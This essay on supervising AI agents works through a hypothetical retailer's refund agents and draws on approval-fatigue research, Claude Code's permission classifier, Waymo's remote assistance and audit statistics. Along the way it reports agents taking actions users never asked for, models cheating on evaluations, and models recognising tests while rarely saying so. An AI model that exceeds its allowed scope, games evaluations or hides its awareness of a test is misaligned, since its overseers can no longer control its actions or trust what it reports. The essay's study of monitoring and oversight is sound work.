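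In the kettle recall, reading the plan takes 20 minutes. Divided among 2,000 payment prompts, the same time would allow only 0.6 seconds for each. Human attention seems to help most when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as who should count as a buyer, and can tell the agent before the work starts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model scored how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

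This comparison covers real work, but it doesn't show how common harm is across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 with the classifier. Applying Anthropic's rates to those flagged sessions would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 with the classifier, making the classifier slightly worse overall. Users also chose which mode to work in, so manual approval would look worse than it is if they kept it for riskier projects.

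### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied failures like this since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth, who had people watch for brief, occasional signals. The participants detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

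Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes several explanations, including depleted attention, weak motivation and mind wandering. None of these explains most of what Anthropic found, because testers were already approving 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session.

Rarity may explain more of it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching an image are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

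The effect also appears in clinics. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

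Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't clearly change. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. The average shift may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Shifts were also larger when people got feedback after each answer, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Developers may learn the same thing from approval prompts, because they usually see that nothing went wrong after they approve a command.

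The comparison of average costs used for late returns also shows that it is often sensible to want more evidence of a rare danger. Suppose stopping a harmless action takes the supervisor two minutes, which cost $1. Stopping a $40 refund is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 2.4%. For an action that could do $10,000 of damage, the threshold is 0.01%. Approving by habit may therefore be reasonable for small refunds but terrible for an action that could do that much damage.

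Very rare dangers are the hardest to catch. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The fraud ring's three claims a day are 0.5% of the retailer's total, and any particular trick will be rarer.

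Planting known targets can help people find real ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed extra searches with known targets into the ordinary ones and told people afterwards where the target had been. People then found more of the real targets. A later experiment suggested that this only helps with targets that resemble the planted ones. If a retailer planted only fake barcode photos, the supervisor probably wouldn't get better at spotting invented hospital stays.

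Most of this research used pictures or simple signals, so it can't predict how many bad commands a developer will approve. It does suggest that asking people to concentrate harder is a poor remedy.

### What the classifier sees and what it leaves to people

Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode uses the classifier, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. It first runs a fast check that blocks anything suspicious, then a slower one that reasons about the blocked actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked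 from 8.5% to 0.4%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also leaves out the files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell where the agent got that ID. Anthropic has since given the classifier some more information, such as whether code will go to a public or private destination.

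Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the experiment with testers. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history.

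Unclear consent caused far more errors in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three products tasks such as deleting old files and defined what each agent was allowed to change. The products' own checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions.

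In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers wrongly approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the agents themselves received the limits at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

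So a clear instruction helped more than a better checker. A person who knows the project can sometimes add a limit that nobody wrote down, which is a good reason to have someone read the plan. They are less likely to think of that limit when they are approving individual commands and have reached the 200th of the day.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, or stops if nobody is there to ask. OpenAI similarly instructs Codex to find a safer path after a refusal or to stop and ask the user. OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. But these handovers happen after a checker has blocked something, so a harmful action that it wrongly allows won't reach the person this way.

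Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, companies can require this with rules that block an action or always ask for approval, and Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier. The refund supervisor could use such a rule to make sure the six suspected fraud claims a day reach a person.

People don't always answer carefully when an agent asks for approval, though. Yan had another 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. People who had to approve every action allowed only 40%. People weren't assigned to the two groups entirely at random, because Yan put some later recruits only in the group that set rules.

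### Signs that approval has become a reflex

Reviewers of finished code may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

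Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This looks like habit, but the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more with fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this reflects longer queues, since the figure includes time when nobody was reading.

A high or rising approval rate is therefore weak evidence on its own. These signs are more informative:

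- The supervisor approves claims faster than anyone could read them.
- Approvals come in long unbroken runs, including on days when audits find mistakes.
- The supervisor asks fewer questions, although the agents make as many mistakes as before.
- The supervisor approves planted claims that any careful reader would refuse.

Suppose the 30 claims that reach the refund supervisor each day used to take three hours to review and now take one. The supervisor may have learned to recognize common cases quickly. To test this, the retailer could plant one bad claim a day for 20 working days, with payment on those claims switched off. If the supervisor catches 18, the extra speed probably comes from skill, but if they catch 5, the reviews have largely stopped working.

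The retailer should make this check before using past approvals to decide what agents may do without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" isn't evidence that a person wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. If the retailer lets agents stop asking because 200 requests were approved unread, it will have adopted a rule that nobody considered.

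## Choosing which cases reach the supervisor

The refund supervisor has time for about 30 escalated claims a day, and late returns and suspected fraud already use all of it. Any other claim that needs a person's decision has to replace one of those or take time from audits. The retailer has to choose carefully which claims to escalate, because people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them.

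### From Taylor's reports to active search

Management by exception began as a way to reduce how much managers had to read. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes a manager overwhelmed by "an ocean of letters and reports", who initialed every one and believed this kept him in touch with the company. Under Taylor's exception principle, the manager would receive only short summaries that compared results with past averages or with standards. An assistant would first go through these summaries and point out the exceptions, both the especially bad and the especially good. Taylor wanted the manager to spend the time saved on policy and on judging the important men under him.

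In this scheme, the summaries covered every part of the business, and someone other than the workers compared them with a standard to identify exceptions. A retailer that relies on agents to escalate their own difficult claims lacks that independent check. It may also miss unusually good results. If complaints about refunds suddenly stop, the agents may have improved, or they may be refunding everyone who asks.

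Later research on leadership, especially by the psychologist Bernard Bass, distinguished active from passive management by exception. An active manager looks for mistakes and departures from standards, while a passive manager waits until a problem demands attention. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, note that most descriptions of management by exception assume the passive form, although research on people who supervise automated systems has found that effective supervisors actively search for information. The refund supervisor could do this by spending 20 minutes each morning looking for products or reason codes whose numbers have shifted and reading a few of the claims behind them.

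### When a claim is worth a review

Escalating a claim makes sense when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

A 6-minute review costs $3 in wages at $30 an hour. If the supervisor gives up audit work worth another $3 to do it, the total cost is $6. If the supervisor catches half of all errors, the review is worthwhile only when the expected loss (the chance of an error times the loss it would cause) is above $12.

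| Loss if the agent is wrong | Chance of error that justifies a review |
|---|---|
| $20 (an undeserved refund) | Above 60% |
| $60 (a deserving customer refused) | Above 20% |
| $200 (the largest refund an agent can pay) | Above 6% |
| $1,200 (an honest customer accused of fraud) | Above 1% |

Agents therefore shouldn't escalate a claim just because they are unsure. An agent that has no idea whether a $20 refund is deserved should decide anyway, but an agent that is 98% sure a customer is a fraudster should ask the supervisor.

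By this test, the supervisor shouldn't read late returns. One in ten deserves an exception, so refusing them all costs an average of $6 per return, half the amount that would justify a review. The supervisor reads them for now to learn how many deserve an exception, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

The reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the size of the loss. If a tired supervisor catches only one error in four, the expected loss has to exceed $24 to justify a $6 review. The formula also leaves out the errors a review can introduce. Suppose an agent refuses a refund, and there is a 25% chance that the refusal is wrong and will cost the retailer $60. Catching half of such errors is worth $7.50 per review. But if the supervisor also overturns one in ten correct refusals, losing the retailer $20 each time, the review is worth $6, which only covers its cost.

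### Agents that don't know a case is exceptional

The retailer can estimate its losses and plant bad claims to measure how many errors the supervisor catches. The chance of error is harder to estimate, because the easiest source to use is the agent's own confidence. Suppose the agents misread the opened-box rule and put the chance that a refusal is wrong at 2%. The expected loss seems to be $1.20, so they don't escalate the claim, even though the refusal is certainly wrong. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because to catch this claim the agents would have to escalate every similar claim they were 98% sure about, which could be most of the day's work.

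The retailer needs warning signs that don't depend on the agents' confidence. In *Change Identification*, Lewis (1976) complained that writers on management by exception had rarely explained what an exception is, and defined it as a significant change with an identifiable cause. Suppose the agents usually refuse about 18 of the 30 opened-box claims each day, but refuse 27 one Tuesday. If the claims are unrelated, chance alone would produce that many refusals on fewer than one day in a thousand. If the supervisor edited the instructions on Monday evening, the change also has a likely cause.

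Comparing the agents' results with their past average won't reveal a fault they have had since their first day, because the average already includes it. Taylor's summaries compared results with standards as well as averages. The retailer could use old claims with known answers as its standard.

A big change doesn't always need the supervisor's attention, either. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is unexpected behavior in the process, from an exception, which is a judgment that the people or machines in charge aren't handling a situation well or soon won't be. A storm that breaks 60 extra parcels is an anomaly, but it isn't an exception if the agents settle the resulting claims correctly. An alarm that counts claims will still go off.

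### Stepping in early or late

Dekker and Woods studied a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only for exceptions. No such system existed yet, so they taught the proposed rules to four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, and had them work through invented incidents together. In one, an aircraft's radio failed near two crossing streams of traffic, just after the pilot had reported starting a climb. Nobody could tell how high the aircraft was or where it would land.

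One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might keep the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. If every pilot announced each maneuver, the controllers would be flooded with messages. If they took control of only the nearest aircraft, they might steer those into others that were still choosing their own routes. A general warning wasn't much use when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they needed to intervene at all.

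The controllers' timing determined how they would have to intervene. Early on, they didn't know which aircraft the problem would affect, so they would have had to restrict many of them on little evidence. By waiting, they could learn which few were in danger, but they would then have to take detailed control when the situation was already hard to recover. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and think training can't remove it.

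Automatic alarms don't remove the problem of when to intervene, because someone has to set the threshold, and alarms typically go off too early or too late. Experience may not help much. After a close call, controllers tend to step in earlier. But stepping in early keeps them from finding out whether they needed to, so they may drift back toward waiting, until another close call. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having, so the supervisor can ask questions before it reaches its limit.

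Only four controllers took part, and they discussed a static display without a time limit, so the study can't show how often this would happen in a real control room. The dilemma is also milder when the supervisor can pause the work to gather evidence, which air traffic controllers can't do with an aircraft in midair. Suppose eight customers have claimed refunds for the same lamp by 9:30, all with similar photos. This could be a bad batch or a fraud ring. The supervisor may know which by noon, but the agents may have paid 30 claims by then. The supervisor can hold lamp refunds until noon, though this delays some honest customers by a few hours.

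### How Claude Code users step in

People who use coding agents seem to become more active supervisors with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a message.

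Anthropic attributes the increase in interruptions to experienced users no longer reviewing each action and stepping in only when needed. That is plausible, but some of the increase would probably happen even if users paid no more attention, because someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt a bad action instead of refusing it at the prompt. The data also don't show whether the interruptions were needed, or how many mistakes users missed in the other 91% of turns. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder describes the change less generously, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

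Anthropic published the study in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes the caveat that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

Agents also hand cases to people. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a commentary on the study, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. This is encouraging because an agent that asks can save its user from watching it. But the count can't include the times when the agent should have asked and didn't.

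A developer with one or two agents can watch them work and interrupt them. The refund supervisor has forty agents, so actively supervising them requires searching the records and stopping a whole class of claims when something looks wrong.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo relies mainly on its driverless taxis to decide when to request human help. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle. When a car's driving system is uncertain, it sends a question to an assistant, then decides whether to use the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

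That is about 43 cars per assistant, but many of the cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any given moment. Waymo reports that the fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. At an average of 20 miles an hour, which is only a guess, each car would be on the road for nine or ten hours a day. About 1,200 cars would then be driving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant.

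Most of those cars don't need help either. If each asked one question an hour and an assistant took a minute to answer, only 20 of the 70 assistants would be busy at a time, each with one car. The real rate isn't public, since all seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often assistants step in (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

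The Markey report also describes a case in which a human assistant made things worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on the assistant's incorrect information, although Waymo's cars can reject such advice.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some blocked traffic while they waited.

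The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, so some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

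The staffing had been adequate as long as the cars needed help for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1% of 800 cars, or eight, need help at a given moment. If their problems are unrelated, the number will seldom go above 16. If a blackout raises the chance to 20% for every car, 160 need help at once, more than twice the number of assistants on duty worldwide. A fleet with such spikes and one without them could have the same average over a year.

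A backlog can also make itself worse. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would explain. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

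Waymo also faced Dekker and Woods's dilemma. Early in the blackout, the cars were coping, and the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Waymo wanted to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't suspend service immediately. By the time it did, cars were already stuck in traffic.

### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. After the blackout, it began sending every car information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, it declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on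 stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had also refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

By October, the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). In most of the serious problems that followed the blackout, cars instead kept going when they should have stopped. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported in May that Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop them for flooded lanes. An empty car then drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta.

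In November, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. If these cars never asked for help, more assistants would have made no difference.

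When a car sends fewer requests for help, the assistants have less work but also fewer chances to notice that the car has misinterpreted the road ahead. However, no public evidence connects the freeway incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout.

Waymo has since moved toward stepping in earlier. On November 18, it reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of a storm, then suspended the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later, Waymo paused the service in advance because more storms and very high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This looks like the swing from late to early intervention that Dekker and Woods predicted, though Waymo had good reasons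 to act early, since the forecast was severe and the mayor had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. The pause also prevented anyone from learning how the cars would have performed in those conditions.

### When refund escalations quadruple

The retailer could face something like the blackout if a delivery company's tracking system failed and the agents could no longer check whether parcels had arrived. If escalations rose from 5% of claims to 20%, the supervisor would receive 120 a day instead of 30. Reviewing them would take 720 minutes, but the supervisor has only 360, even after giving up audits.

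Each day of the failure adds 60 claims to the backlog, so 180 are waiting after three days. Once tracking works again, the supervisor can review 60 claims a day and the usual 30 escalations arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another six days, for a total of nine working days without audits. If the supervisor resumes audits as soon as tracking returns, the backlog never shrinks.

A second supervisor could cover the other 360 minutes for $180 a day. If surges occur on 3 of every 20 working days, the retailer would pay $3,600 over those 20 days for $540 worth of help. It would be cheaper to train someone whose normal work can wait and borrow them during a surge. At the city's hearing on the blackout, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood similarly said that Waymo needed to be able to add staff in emergencies. But borrowed staff need to learn the refund policy beforehand, since nobody will have time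 to teach them during a surge.

Pausing does less harm if the work can wait safely. The agents could mark the 90 extra claims "waiting for tracking", tell the customers about the delay and carry on with other claims. Tracking data may let the agents settle most of them later without the supervisor. A pause is less useful when waiting won't bring new information, as when a customer returned an item late because she was in hospital.

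Driverless cars can't always pause safely. Smith argues that a stop in a traffic lane shouldn't count as reaching a safe state if a human driver wouldn't stop that way. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes cars that ran out of power while idling in holiday traffic and then blocked the road for hours.

The supervisor can also decide all the similar claims with one rule, much as Waymo did when it gave every car information about power cuts. Suppose the supervisor spends 60 minutes reading 10 of the 90 extra claims and another 60 writing a temporary rule: "While tracking is down, pay claims for missing parcels up to $50 if the customer has reported no other missing parcel this year. Hold the rest." The usual 30 escalations take 180 minutes, which brings the total to 300 and leaves an hour to check 10 of the claims the agents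 settle under the rule.

A mistake in that ruling would affect every claim it covers, and dishonest customers may soon learn that the retailer is paying for missing parcels without proof. The supervisor should therefore test the ruling on some earlier claims before using it, and have it expire when tracking returns. The retailer would probably pause the claims first and write the ruling once the supervisor has read enough of them to know that they are alike.

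Some surges in cases have no common cause that the supervisor could settle with one ruling. After Christmas, for example, returns of every kind may double, including late and suspicious ones, and the retailer will have to add people or issue refunds more slowly.

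## Auditing a sample of finished work

On a normal day the supervisor can audit 30 of the 570 claims that the refund agents settle without escalating. The retailer has to judge the rest from this sample, so it needs to know how much it can conclude when the audit finds no errors, and how the supervisor should pick the claims.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the supervisor checks 30 claims at random and finds no mistakes. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no mistakes is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, or 10% for 30 claims. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or haven't yet had a disaster with a procedure.

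| Clean random audits | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong claims per day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one day) | 10% | 57 |
| 150 (one week) | 2% | 11 |
| 600 (20 working days) | 0.5% | 3 |
| 3,000 (100 working days) | 0.1% | 0.6 |

One day of audits with no mistakes is therefore weak evidence. Finding one mistake in 600 audits raises the bound from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and finding three raises it to 1.3%.

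The bound applies only to the work the supervisor sampled from. If the retailer switches to a new model after ten days, the 300 audits before the switch are weak evidence about the agents now running. The 300 audits after the switch give a bound of 1%.

Treating the bound as an estimate is also a mistake. A retailer that multiplies 10% by 570 claims and $20 per undeserved refund will conclude that it is losing $1,140 a day, when the real loss may be a tenth of that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservative figures can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information. For example, the agents may have correctly settled 270 old claims with known answers before they started work. If those claims resemble the new ones, and nobody used them to tune the instructions, the supervisor has 300 clean checks after the first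 day instead of 30, and the bound falls from 10% to 1%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes them even more pessimistic. Suppose the supervisor audits ten unopened items, ten damaged items and ten opened boxes, and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 26% for each kind of claim. But if all three error rates were that high, the chance of 30 clean audits would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

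### How long a rare mistake goes unnoticed

Suppose the agents get one claim in a thousand seriously wrong, for example by refunding $200 for an item the customer never sent back. If the supervisor audits 30 random claims a day, finding the first such mistake takes about 33 working days on average. The supervisor also has a one in twenty chance of finding none in 100 working days, in which case the agents will have made about 57 of these mistakes by then.

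The supervisor audits one claim in 19, so the agents have made a given mistake an average of 19 times by the time the supervisor first finds it. This average doesn't depend on how rare the mistake is. If the mistake were ten times rarer, the supervisor would take ten times as long to find it, but the agents would also make it a tenth as often.

So the retailer can decide whether random audits are enough by multiplying the loss from one mistake by 19. For undeserved $20 refunds, the result is $380, which the retailer can probably accept. False accusations of fraud cost $1,200 each, so the result is $22,800, which is far too much for the retailer to rely on audits alone.

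### Random audits, risky claims and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to monitor government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this method as active but costly, and list reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings as examples. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies. Congress can therefore hold few hearings without neglecting its job.

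The retailer's audits are police patrols, and its customers' complaints are fire alarms. A customer who ordered a red kettle and received a blue one knows better than any auditor that the order was wrong, and investigating her complaint takes one review.

But *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) points out that people who wrongly receive a benefit, like Kerr's overpaid insurance customers, don't complain. In Prendergast's model, officials who fear investigation also avoid complaints by giving people what they want. The organization counters this by ignoring some legitimate complaints and checking more of the cases nobody complained about.

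Refund agents have no jobs to lose, so the retailer can follow up every complaint without making them timid. But if a supervisor edits the instructions after each complaint, the agents will gradually become too generous, so some audits have to cover paid claims.

Most people who lose small amounts don't complain to the authorities either. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses customer lists from nine US consumer-protection cases to compare the numbers of victims and complaints. In the five cases where the average loss was roughly $30 to $110, the authorities received between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the other four, where victims typically lost $500 or more, they received between 28 and 144.

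Areas with more Black or Hispanic residents also had fewer complaints per victim. Raval estimates that the rate falls by 61% as the share of Black residents goes from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. The gap appeared for both small and large losses, so Raval doubts that people didn't know where to complain and suspects lower social trust.

Those complaints went to government agencies and groups such as Better Business Bureaus, and customers probably complain to a shop much more readily. But if the three customers a day who get the wrong kettle complained at even the highest rate for small losses, the retailer would hear from one about every 46 working days. A fault that mostly affects people who rarely complain could last even longer.

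The supervisor can also direct audits toward claims that are more likely to be wrong. The table compares 30 random audits a day with 30 weighted by risk, using an assumed error rate for each kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Per day | Assumed error rate | Random audits | Risk-weighted audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened, within 30 days | 420 | 0.5% | 22 | 5 |
| Damaged in transit | 120 | 5% | 6 | 15 |
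| Opened box | 30 | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| Mistakes found per day | | | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Risk weighting finds three times as many mistakes, but it overstates the error rate. Finding 1.8 mistakes in 30 audits suggests a rate of 6%, while the true rate is about 2%. To correct this, the supervisor has to multiply each mistake by the number of claims its audit represents: 84 for unopened items, 8 for damaged ones and 3 for opened boxes.

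The weights also depend on what the retailer already believes is risky. If a new fault affected one in a hundred unopened items, a supervisor auditing five of those items a day would take 20 working days on average to find it, compared with about five days under random selection. Software can reduce this problem by comparing dates and warehouse scans for all 420 claims every night. Some random audits are still necessary to find mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

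### How shared faults change the reading of a sample

With forty copies of one agent, all 600 audits count as evidence about each copy. If forty human clerks handled the claims, the supervisor would have to judge each one separately on only 15 audits, and 15 clean audits rule out only error rates above 18%. The supervisor should record which version each copy runs and whether it keeps its own memory, to know when audits of one copy no longer count as evidence about the others.

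When the agents are alike, a mistake in the sample is also more likely to be one they all make. Suppose the retailer runs the agents for 20 days before it starts auditing, and all of them misread the opened-box policy. On the first day of audits, the supervisor has about an 80% chance of picking at least one opened-box claim. That one claim could lead the supervisor to 600 wrong decisions. The supervisor should search the records for every claim the agents decided under the same rule and rerun those claims with payments switched off.

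A fault with a rare trigger is much harder to find. Suppose whenever a customer paid partly with a gift card, the agents refund the full price to her credit card and restore the gift card's balance. If this affects one claim in a thousand in November, 600 random audits have a 55% chance of missing it. In January, when people return Christmas presents, it might affect one claim in ten, or 57 a day. The supervisor would almost certainly find it on the first day, but by then the agents would have made dozens of wrong payments.

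The November audits would still have given a correct bound for November's claims. But the agents were wrong about every gift-card claim, and the overall error rate was low only because there were so few such claims. The supervisor can look for such faults by listing the payment methods, product types, delivery companies and other features that vary between claims, and auditing at least one claim with each. The retailer can also invent claims with unusual combinations of features and have the agents process them. Running each one a few times should be enough to find a fault that affects every such claim, but not one that appears only occasionally.

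### Mistakes that the auditor misses

These calculations assume that the supervisor notices every mistake in an audited claim. People are poor at spotting rare problems, so after weeks of clean audits the supervisor will probably miss some. If the supervisor catches a share c of the mistakes, the bound becomes 3/(n × c). At c = 0.5, 600 clean audits give a bound of 1% instead of 0.5%, and the average time to find the one-in-a-thousand mistake rises from 33 working days to 67.

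To estimate c, a colleague can plant claims with known mistakes among those the supervisor audits. If the supervisor catches 10 of 20, the best estimate of c is 50%, but c could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The bound could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.8%.

Automated checkers need the same test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect models cheating in evaluations and tested it on examples found by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

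Auditors can also see mistakes that aren't there. If the supervisor wrongly faults 2% of correct decisions, 600 audits will produce about 12 false findings, which could easily outnumber the real ones. A second person should check each apparent mistake before anyone changes a rule because of it.

### Agents that suspect a test

The retailer can also plant invented claims in the queue to see how the agents handle them, but some models often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The retailer therefore can't rule out that an agent recognized a test just because it didn't mention one.

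An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. Cheema complains that the company hardly estimates how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

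It isn't obvious whether agents behave better or worse when they are being evaluated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. However, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that one recent model misbehaved much less in a planted case when told about the test, though peralice calls the result very tentative.

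Planted claims could therefore make the refund agents look better or worse than they are. Such claims are still useful for rare triggers, especially if the retailer makes them by changing one detail of a real claim. Random audits of finished work avoid most of this problem because the supervisor picks the claims after the agents have settled them, so nothing about a claim can show an agent whether anyone will audit it.

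### Checking the records instead of the work

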